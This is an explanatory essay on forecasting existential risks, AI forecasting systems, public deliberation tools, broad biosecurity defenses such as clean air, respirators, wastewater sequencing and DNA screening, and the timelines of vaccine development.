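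Other explanations reflect less well on the tournament itself. Participants who commented on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* recalled hastily written notes, anonymous teammates, and replies that took more than a week to arrive. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also hardly a neutral sample, since about 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

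The institute later tried again with 22 people and much more discussion. Those worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe from it by 2100 at about 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments fairly well, but their estimates did not converge. They also looked for events before 2030 that would settle the dispute, but the answer to the best question they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

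The worried group and the skeptics agreed more about the distant future. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the worried group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the skeptics saw a 30% chance. Such outcomes included extinction, but also a loss of half the population along with a large fall in human well-being. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when AI becomes dangerous, which makes forecasts of AI progress especially important.

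### The forecasts that have come due

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual participants did no better than simply predicting no change or extrapolating the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain, but still did not clearly beat extrapolating the trend.

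The largest surprises were about AI, whose progress superforecasters and experts both underestimated. In the tournament, they predicted how AI would score on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and reading and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. AI achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025, and superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by then at 2.3%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, however. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons in 2024, while the median forecast was 320,000 tons among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

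More recent forecasts of AI had the same fault. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

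The writer Benjamin Todd chose which forecasts to score, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32% on a difficult mathematics test by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters on his list correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth so far. But the misses on AI's abilities are too large and consistent to be bad luck. They look like a shared error, which averaging forecasts cannot remove. Todd thinks he went wrong partly by assuming the faster progress that began in 2024 might return to the earlier trend.

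### Can short questions tell us about extinction?

The tournament participants who forecast the next two years most accurately disagreed about the next 80. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about extinction from each threat, so the record so far gives little reason to trust one side over the other.

Waiting will not quickly settle disagreements about extinction risk. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 0.01% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The first estimate implies a 99% chance of surviving the next century, and the second implies about 90%. Extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, and a century of survival would favor the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.1.

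Small probabilities are also hard to put into numbers. When the institute asked the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. Superforecasters and experts are used to thinking about probabilities and may be less sensitive to the wording, but the institute had not tested this. Karger told 80,000 Hours that most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

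Short questions can still show when an estimate needs revising. After the tournament, participants said how they would update if AI able to replace human labor cheaply arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered would raise their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts would raise theirs from 2% to 6%. AI has since progressed much faster than the superforecasters expected. By their reasoning, 0.38% was probably too low, although this evidence does not show whether 1% is right.

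### AI forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
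| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Chance could easily explain the small summer gap. Individually, four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten, so adding weaker forecasters more than canceled any benefit from a larger crowd.

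Other contests show similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models were probably level with superforecasters on the institute's own test. The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. One of Metaculus's own bots, built on an ordinary commercial model, came 37th among 551 participants in summer 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By August 20, 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the bots, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In November, Alexander wrote that AI now matches or outdoes top human forecasters on traditional questions, citing the Cup as an example.

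AI is therefore becoming a substitute for human forecasters as well as an aid to them. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas an AI system can answer almost any question immediately. A small health ministry could use one to get daily forecasts of hundreds of outbreaks. Forecasting remains a non-AI route because people could still do it without AI, though more slowly.

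AI systems are less reliable on the questions that matter most for policy, those about what would happen if a government adopted a measure. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions. The researchers he consulted thought AI had since improved but was still behind the best superforecasters.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Suppose countries that screen orders for synthetic DNA have fewer laboratory accidents. The screening might prevent accidents, or careful governments might be more likely both to screen orders and to prevent accidents in other ways. The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to test whether AI can distinguish causes from correlations. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

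AI forecasters also share the human tendency to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. AI systems learn from human writing and often resemble one another, so a government that consulted several might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

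### Do better forecasts change decisions?

The American intelligence services paid for the research that produced superforecasting and then mostly did not use it. This surprised Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz because crowd forecasts had often been more accurate than traditional intelligence analysis. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), they interviewed national security professionals to find out why the services had mostly not used the research.

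Samotin and colleagues identified three main obstacles: bureaucratic politics, officials' limited interest in probabilities, and ignorance of the forecasting platforms. Karger adds that analysts had little to gain from taking part, because a bad forecast could embarrass them and people might forget a good one. He has some sympathy for officials who want an explanation before they act on a number. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes a new program designed around the decisions officials have to make.

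More accurate forecasts matter only when they could change a decision. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss, so it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 2%. Revising the estimate from 1% to 3% would change the decision, but revising it from 20% to 30% would not. Similarly, the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at about an eighth of the experts' estimate, but Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks.

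Forecasts change decisions most reliably when someone has agreed in advance what to do about them. In July 2020 a flood forecast for Bangladesh crossed a threshold set by the United Nations, triggering the release of about $5 million for food, cash and supplies before the water peaked. A World Bank insurance scheme for pandemics required confirmed cases and deaths, and paid out only in April 2020, when Covid-19 had spread around the world. Similar thresholds could trigger funding for vaccines or the closure of a laboratory. But a government would have far less reason to trust a threshold for an unprecedented pandemic than one for floods, because forecasters can check flood models against hundreds of past floods.

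### Citizens' assemblies

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast, because people want different things. A citizens' assembly brings together members of the public, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, to hear evidence and recommend a policy.

Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens and a chairperson to consider its near-total ban on abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for decades. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted supported access to abortion without restriction as to reason. The next year, 66% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the ban. The similar percentages suggest that the assembly represented the public well, but they don't show that it changed public opinion. The assembly probably had more effect by showing politicians that a referendum was safe.

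France's climate assembly had less influence. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter," but after its 150 members made 149 proposals in 2020, Parliament and the government weakened or dropped many of them. When the members met again, they rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

There is better evidence that deliberation changes participants' views. In 2019 researchers brought 523 American voters together for a weekend of discussion in Texas and surveyed a similar group that stayed at home. Among participating Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to return legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats also changed their views on some of their party's more expensive proposals. The discussions had trained moderators and balanced briefing materials, which most political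 arguments lack.

### Taiwan and Community Notes

Software lets far more people take part in public deliberation than a meeting room can hold. On Polis, an online tool that civic activists in Taiwan began using in 2015, participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those of others. They can't reply, so they gain little by insulting anyone. A statistical program groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports.

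The activists used Polis to discuss whether Uber should operate legally in Taiwan. Participants divided into groups for and against the company, but both groups supported insurance for passengers and fair rules for taxis. The government included several of the points they agreed on in new regulations in 2016. By 2018, the activists' project, vTaiwan, had discussed 26 issues, and about 80% had led to some government action. Most of the 26 issues concerned technology or online business, and officials could ignore the results. The project later became much less active.

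The social media platform X uses a similar idea in Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to misleading posts. Simple majority voting would let the larger political side win every dispute. The program instead explains each rating as

*rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

It estimates these quantities from people's ratings of many notes. If only one side likes a note, the product of the two viewpoints accounts for most of its good ratings, and the helpfulness term stays low. If people who usually disagree like the same note, that product can't account for its good ratings, so the helpfulness term rises. X shows the note once that term passes a threshold. Researchers call this a bridging algorithm.

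Isaac Slaughter and colleagues reported in 2025 that once a Community Note appeared on an X post, it reduced further reposts by about 46%. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the spreading happened before the note appeared. X never shows most of the notes that users write, because they don't win support from both sides. In a fast-moving pandemic, a correction might arrive too late or not at all.

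### The Habermas Machine

In October 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described an AI mediator named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and another model predicted how each member would rank them and picked the statement with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticized that statement, and the system revised it.

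Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The human mediators were other participants, so the study does not show that the system outperforms professionals. The members also never spoke to one another, and talking face to face may be part of the appeal of assemblies. Governments will want to know whether agreement lasts after the exercise and whether it holds once party politics is involved, which the 2024 experiments were not designed to test.

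In a public trial of a related approach in early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss the future of their area and cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted the ideas and summarized where people agreed. Analysts could have done this by hand, but it would have taken them weeks. The AI complemented Polis, which already worked without it.

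These methods are harder to apply to existential risks because participants rarely control the danger. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, agreed on a declaration about climate change and presented it at that year's United Nations climate conference. No government had promised to follow it. That might have changed if even a few governments had committed beforehand to vote on its proposals, but drafting the declaration faster would not have helped.

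## Biosecurity measures that work against any pathogen: clean air, masks, detection and screening

Forecasters can warn that an engineered pandemic is likely without knowing which pathogen will cause it. That uncertainty makes vaccines and drugs hard to prepare, because most of them work against one pathogen or a few close relatives, and someone who designs a virus can choose one that those vaccines and drugs don't stop. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on biodefense, argues that attackers have too many options for defenders to prepare for each one separately. It cites the Soviet Union's secret program, whose scientists worked on a strain of plague resistant to more than 15 kinds of antibiotics.

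Some defenses work against any pathogen. Filters trap airborne particles because of their size, and ultraviolet light damages the genes of any microbe it reaches. These defenses also work from the first day of an outbreak. *Physical Defenses*, a page by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argues that they could protect health workers and keep vital services running while scientists develop a vaccine. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* adds that good enough defenses might deter an attacker, though its author used to work on ultraviolet light and acknowledges a possible bias.

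Clean air and masks would do little against diseases that spread through water or insect bites. But airborne viruses are probably the greatest danger, because people can't avoid sharing air.

### Pushing the reproduction number below 1

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If *R* is 4, one case leads to four more, then 16, then 64. If *R* is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

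Suppose a virus has an *R* of 4, and that air filters, ultraviolet lamps and masks each cut transmission by 40%. If their effects are independent, then

*R = 4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.86*

With only two of the measures, *R* would be 1.44, and 1,000 infections would lead to about 38,000 in the tenth round, compared with about 230 with all three. So adding a measure that looks weak by itself can turn a growing outbreak into a shrinking one.

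A cut of 40% is plausible. In a late 2020 comparison of 169 elementary schools in the US state of Georgia, Covid-19 cases were 37% lower in schools that required teachers and staff to wear masks, and 39% lower in schools that had improved their ventilation. However, the schools had chosen their own measures, so the careful ones may have had fewer cases for other reasons.

It is optimistic to assume that the measures work independently. Suppose half of all infections happen at home, where nobody uses the measures, and each measure prevents 80% of infections elsewhere. Each one alone still cuts total transmission by 40%. But even all three together prevent no infections at home, so *R* falls only to about 2 and the outbreak keeps growing.

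Something similar may have happened with measles. Around 1940 the engineer William Wells put ultraviolet lamps in classrooms near Philadelphia. Non-immune pupils in those rooms caught measles about a quarter as often as those in rooms without lamps. Later trials elsewhere found much smaller benefits. In one trial, the children also rode to school together on crowded buses, where they may have infected each other.

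### Ventilation and filtration

An infected person breathes out tiny particles that can float for hours. If the air in a room mixes well, the amount of virus in it settles at roughly

*concentration = virus released per hour / (room volume × air changes per hour)*

An air change is a volume of clean air, either from outdoors or through a filter, equal to the volume of the room. Going from one air change an hour to five cuts the concentration of virus in the air by 80%, but adding another four cuts what remains by only 44%. Ultraviolet lamps clean the same air, so they also add less in a room that already has good filters. This is another reason not to multiply the measures' effects as if they were independent. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps also do little for two people talking face to face, because the virus reaches the listener before they can remove or inactivate it.

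An Italian study of more than 10,000 classrooms also found that Covid-19 infections were about 40% lower in classrooms with 2.4 air changes an hour than in those without mechanical ventilation, 67% lower with four, and 83% lower with six. Only 316 of the classrooms had mechanical ventilation, and their schools may have differed in other ways.

Air filtration can be cheap. Anyone can tape four or five furnace filters to a household fan for less than $100 and get roughly four or five air changes an hour in an ordinary classroom. A country with three million classrooms could equip them all for about $300 million, not counting electricity and replacement filters.

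Maintenance is likely to fail first. Filters clog, and teachers turn off noisy fans. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 41% of American school districts needed to update or replace the heating and ventilation systems in at least half of their schools. Congress gave schools about $190 billion in pandemic aid, which they could spend on ventilation. But the money was temporary, and districts had to weigh ventilation against tutoring and salaries.

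### Far-ultraviolet light

Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC) has wavelengths of roughly 200 to 235 nanometers, according to *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months*. It damages a microbe's genes and proteins, which leaves the microbe unable to infect anyone. Proteins absorb this light so strongly that little of it gets through the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears over the eye, so the lamps can shine into occupied rooms. Viruses are much too thin to be protected in this way. Conventional germicidal lamps use light of about 254 nanometers, which can burn skin and eyes, so builders put them near the ceiling or inside air ducts.

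In a British test, researchers sprayed bacteria into a room-sized chamber that already had three air changes an hour. Five far-UVC lamps cut the live bacteria in the air by 98.4%. *Exploring Far UVC Blueprint Biosecurity's 266 page report* equates this to 184 air changes an hour, compared with the five that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends.

Nobody was living or working in the chamber, and the effect on infections in ordinary buildings is much less certain. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* estimates that germicidal ultraviolet light of all kinds can reduce airborne spread by 30% to 75%. A 30% cut would lower an *R* of 4 to 2.8, and a 75% cut would lower it to 1. In a randomized trial published in 2025, Australian care homes had about 9% fewer respiratory infections with conventional germicidal lamps in their shared areas, but the difference could easily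 be due to chance. Residents spend much of their time in their bedrooms, so the trial doesn't rule out a larger effect where lamps cover the whole building.

Far-UVC appears to be safe for skin and eyes at permitted doses, but researchers still want longer studies of the eyes and of people with unusually sensitive skin. The lamps also make ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with household chemicals to form fine particles. Ventilation removes ozone, so powerful lamps are least suitable for poorly ventilated rooms, where they would otherwise be most useful.

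Cost is another obstacle. Far-UVC lamps are getting cheaper but still cost more than conventional ones. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) cites preliminary analyses suggesting that far-UVC could be highly cost-effective, but lists the upfront investment as one difficulty for hospitals.

Public acceptance of far-UVC lamps may be harder to win than good laboratory results. Many people will be wary of an invisible radiation source overhead, and hospitals and schools will want large trials first. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* explains that no manufacturer will pay for these trials because its competitors could use a good result to sell their own lamps. Governments or philanthropists could fund them fairly easily. In the United States, no authority is clearly responsible for regulating the lamps either. AI might help to design better lamps, but it could not shorten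 a study of how five years of exposure affects people's eyes.

### Reusable respirators for essential workers

A reusable half-mask respirator seals around the nose and mouth, and its wearer inhales through replaceable filters. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted one reduces the contamination its wearer breathes to a tenth of the level in the surrounding air. Many industrial models release the wearer's breath through an unfiltered valve, which does not protect other people. If two coworkers wore respirators with an added filter that stopped nine-tenths of the virus they exhaled, each would get about a hundredth of the dose from the other that they would get without masks.

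For a lethal airborne virus that spreads too fast for vaccines, *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the United States stockpile enough respirators with filtered exhalation for its whole vital workforce. It also recommends cleaning the air in vital workplaces at a rate equal to 2.5 air changes an hour. Protecting the workers who supply food, water and electricity would also reduce *R* indirectly, because other people could stay at home for longer.

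If the country has 50 million such workers and a reusable mask with spare filters costs $50, the stockpile would cost $2.5 billion. Giving each worker a $1 disposable respirator every day for six months would cost about $9 billion. A hospital network in Pittsburgh that switched to reusable respirators in 2020 estimated that they cost no more than a tenth as much per month as disinfecting and reusing disposable ones.

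Governments have failed to buy and maintain enough masks before. In March 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million disposable N95 respirators, while officials thought the country might need 3.5 billion masks in a severe pandemic. The government had not replaced most of the respirators it handed out during the 2009 flu pandemic. California had spent more than $200 million on mobile hospitals and a stockpile that included 50 million respirators, then in 2011 stopped paying the $5.8 million a year needed to maintain them. Officials already understood the danger when they made these budget decisions, so better predictions would probably not have changed what they decided.

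People also have to wear the masks. In a trial in 600 villages in Bangladesh, researchers gave out free masks and promoted them heavily. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. Workers trained to use respirators and facing a much deadlier virus would probably do better. Patel and colleagues assume that the government acts quickly and the public widely complies, because they wanted to know whether the equipment would be good enough if used well.

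Patel and colleagues also consider a pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment. Stopping person-to-person transmission would not stop it, because people could catch it from their surroundings. They propose fully sealed suits and shelters with filtered air, and say that engineers still need to build and test prototypes of the shelters.

### Sequencing wastewater and travelers

These measures don't help much if people start using them too late. A virus that spread for weeks before causing symptoms could infect much of the population before doctors noticed it. Metagenomic sequencing of wastewater, which Ord describes, could reveal such a virus earlier.

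Sewage, however, contains far more genetic material from bacteria than from human viruses. If a virus accounts for a fraction *f* of the sequences, and a laboratory needs to see *n* of them before it raises an alarm, it has to read

*n / f*

sequences in total. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, estimated *f* by comparing sewage data with local infection rates. With the best of three American sampling methods, when 1% of people caught Covid-19 in a week, about one sequence in four million came from the virus. Finding 100 of them would take about 400 million sequences a week. With the worst method, it would take 260 billion.

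Grimm and colleagues turned these figures into the yearly cost of monitoring one site. The ranges come from differences between the sampling methods.

| Type of virus | Detected before 1% of people have caught it | Detected before 0.01% have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, which spreads through feces | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Covid-19 virus | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
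| Covid-19 virus, with a kit that concentrates known respiratory viruses | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

The kit makes detection much cheaper, but it works by latching on to known viruses and might make an unfamiliar one harder to find. It therefore loses some of the generality that makes sequencing attractive.

If *R* is 4 and each round of infections takes five days, a virus in a city of a million people would take about 17 days to go from 100 infections (0.01% of the population) to 10,000 (1%). That would be long enough to hand out respirators and close crowded places.

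Sequencing may not detect a virus sooner than ordinary doctors do if the virus makes people obviously ill. Doctors in Wuhan noticed Covid-19 in late December 2019. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London later estimated that about 4,000 of the area's 11 million people, or 0.04%, had fallen ill by January 18. A system that needed 1% of the population to catch the virus would have detected it much later. Sequencing is therefore most useful against a virus that spreads without obvious symptoms, and even then the outbreak may start in a place that nobody monitors.

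Aircraft waste is a promising place to look for new viruses, because travelers carry them between continents and the waste contains fewer sewer bacteria than city sewage. *New preprint* (McLaren, 2026) reports that human viruses made up about 13 times as large a share of the genetic material in aircraft waste at Boston's airport as in the city's sewage. If one person in 1,000 had Covid-19, the sequencing needed to find the virus would cost about $75 with aircraft waste, compared with $1,000 with sewage. The comparison used samples from only four days in December 2023. Aircraft samples also come from far fewer people, so they could miss a rare infection.

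A network of laboratories called CASPER already sequences American sewage. It once detected a single case of measles in an area of more than a million people, according to a March 2026 update by SecureBio (2026), which helps to run the network, but nobody knows how many other measles cases it missed. The network's fastest result took seven days from sample to warning. With an *R* of 4 and five days per round of infection, infections would grow about sevenfold in that time. SecureBio hopes to cut the delay to five days and eventually to three. In three days, infections would slightly more than double.

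US funding for pathogen sequencing is falling when it should be rising. Adalja, Cicero and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance*, report that the CDC spent about $360 million a year on it from 2020 to 2025, mostly from emergency funds. This paid for about 1,500 sites covering 45% of the population. Funding fell to $155 million in 2026, and the president has requested $70 million for 2027. Most existing programs look only for known diseases, and some airport programs don't routinely send their results to the nearest city. Adalja and colleagues also warn that sequencing everything in a sample can pick up human genes, so the programs need privacy rules to keep the public's trust.

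A system aimed at unknown viruses would cost less than the programs have lost. To catch a silent virus, Patel and colleagues recommend reading 145 billion sequences a day from ten major airports, along with nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. At recent prices, the airport sequencing alone would cost about $50 million a year. Grimm, in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, proposes a national system that would cost up to $100 million a year.

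### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Companies that screen orders check who the customer is and compare the sequence with a list of dangerous ones. Unlike an air filter, screening requires some knowledge of the pathogen. But it can stop an attack before an outbreak begins, and one system covers every threat on the list.

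Companies began voluntarily screening synthetic DNA orders in the mid-2000s, a few years after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the think tank IFP, argues that synthetic DNA is the best place to block an attacker, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires it and a small number of companies fill most complex orders. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the AI policy group ARI, cites an expert estimate that 20% of orders still go unscreened.

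IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030 and 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and their checks caught 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of getting caught. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen would face almost no risk, so IFP wants companies and regulators to keep attackers unsure which suppliers screen.

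On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires DNA screening in part of the American market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers, use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that the software has not approved. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

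The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so suppliers that serve only these customers have little reason to pay for screening. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) points out that such suppliers can undercut responsible companies on price and speed. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report, 王 (2026) quotes the Stanford biologist Drew Endy, who calls the change real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back.

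Congress could close much of this gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January, and NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and apply the rules to every supplier. Congress has not passed either bill. Several large DNA companies support the Senate bill, according to the Office of Senator Cotton, which makes sense if they already pay for screening and their competitors don't. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

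An American law would not bind a supplier that sells only elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that foreign companies might adopt screening to keep access to American customers. This incentive could spread screening faster than a treaty because it doesn't require governments to agree, but it wouldn't affect companies with no American customers.

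### How AI helps with sequencing and screening

In wastewater monitoring, AI mainly saves experts' time. SecureBio's software flags a small fraction of sequences as suspicious, but the network now processes so many sequences that even this fraction threatened to overwhelm the people checking them. AI models now handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%. Without AI, SecureBio would need about five times as much human checking or would have to accept more missed warnings. AI therefore complements human checking, but people might no longer be able to take over its share if the amount of data grew another hundredfold.

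AI's effect on DNA screening is less straightforward, because it can help harmful designs evade screening but can also help improve it. In a 2025 study in *Science*, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer and found that screening software missed some of the new versions. Before publishing, they warned the software's developers and used the redesigned proteins to help improve the software. The updated programs caught most of the redesigned proteins that seemed likely to work.

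*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder test of four updated programs. Two performed well without further changes, and new versions of the other two improved. The paper still calls for new approaches to screening, because AI design tools will also improve. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one approach Google DeepMind has tried, a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins that a DNA company could recognize. But a watermark helps only if the customer used a design tool that adds one.

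In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, accept that screening may become less reliable than they had hoped. They say they would give it lower priority if it did. They are already starting work on other parts of the supply chain, such as contract laboratories and automated ones.

A fixed list of known sequences will miss more as design tools improve, so sequence screening is a fairly good example for people who think that only AI can defend against AI. But a supplier can also refuse a customer who won't prove their identity, however unfamiliar the sequence is. Filters and respirators would also work against an AI-designed airborne virus, because it would still have to travel in particles.

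## Vaccines and drugs: which steps AI can speed up

Clean air and masks can slow an outbreak, but people can't wear respirators forever. To end an outbreak, doctors usually want medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs, antibodies and diagnostic tests. AI seems able to help a lot with these because it can already design new proteins, but how much time it would save in an emergency depends on which steps are slow.

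### How Moderna spent 342 days

Officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019, and Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome on January 11, 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and US government scientists had settled on a vaccine design. It was an mRNA vaccine, which gives the body's cells genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognize it. Developers can adapt such a vaccine to a new virus mostly by changing the instructions.

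| Step | Period in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | January 11 to January 13 | 2 |
| Make the first doses, test them in the laboratory and prepare a trial | January 13 to March 16 | 63 |
| Test safety and dose in small trials | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
| Test protection in a large trial, up to the first results | July 27 to November 16 | 112 |
| Complete the data and get emergency authorization in the United States | November 16 to December 18 | 32 |

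Manufacturing has no separate row because the US government paid Moderna to start making doses in bulk before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The two-day design relied on years of research into related coronaviruses, from which scientists had learned which protein to target and how to keep it in the right shape.

Delivery took longer than all the other steps combined. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India, which was supposed to make many of the doses for poor countries, restricted exports during its own wave of infections in 2021. About one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine a year after the first authorizations, and about one in four after two years.

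### What instant design would save

If a step takes up a share *s* of the total time, and AI makes that step *k* times faster, then

*new time = old time × (1 − s + s/k)*

If design takes 5% of development time, making it instantaneous saves at most 5%. Designing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took two days, or 0.6% of the time from genome to authorization, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days. The human trials took 245 days, or 72%.

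The large trial shows why this part is hard to speed up. Moderna gave about 15,000 volunteers the vaccine and another 15,000 a placebo, in two doses four weeks apart. Researchers counted only illnesses that began at least two weeks after the second dose, or six weeks after the first. They then had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus. By the first analysis, 95 had fallen ill, 90 of them in the placebo group. A more effective vaccine needs fewer cases to show that it works, but some volunteers still have to get sick.

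### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 countries set a goal of having countermeasures ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The G20 endorsed this 100 Days Mission later that year, according to Devex. By day 100, regulators should have approved a rapid test and given emergency authorization to a first treatment and a vaccine. Factories should also be ready to make the vaccine in bulk, with public vaccination to follow.

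The plan assumes that scientists have done most of the work before the outbreak, on related viruses and on adaptable methods such as mRNA, and that the virus will not spread widely within 100 days. A virus with an *R* of 4 and five days per round, as in the earlier examples, will have infected most of the population long before then. If clean air and masks cut *R* to 1.44, infections per round would still grow about 1,500-fold in 100 days. Starting from 10 infections, that would be 15,000 per round, so most people would still be uninfected when the vaccine was ready.

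The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas." Only one vaccine candidate for the diseases it tracks, a children's vaccine against mpox, had moved into the final phase of trials. All three experimental drugs for MERS, a coronavirus disease much deadlier than Covid-19, were no longer in active development. Hantaan virus, which rodents spread, had no approved products and no candidates in human trials.

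A severe test of the mission began in May 2026, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus. No vaccine is licensed for Bundibugyo, although one called Ervebo is licensed for its relative Zaire Ebola, the virus that caused the West African epidemic of 2014–2016.

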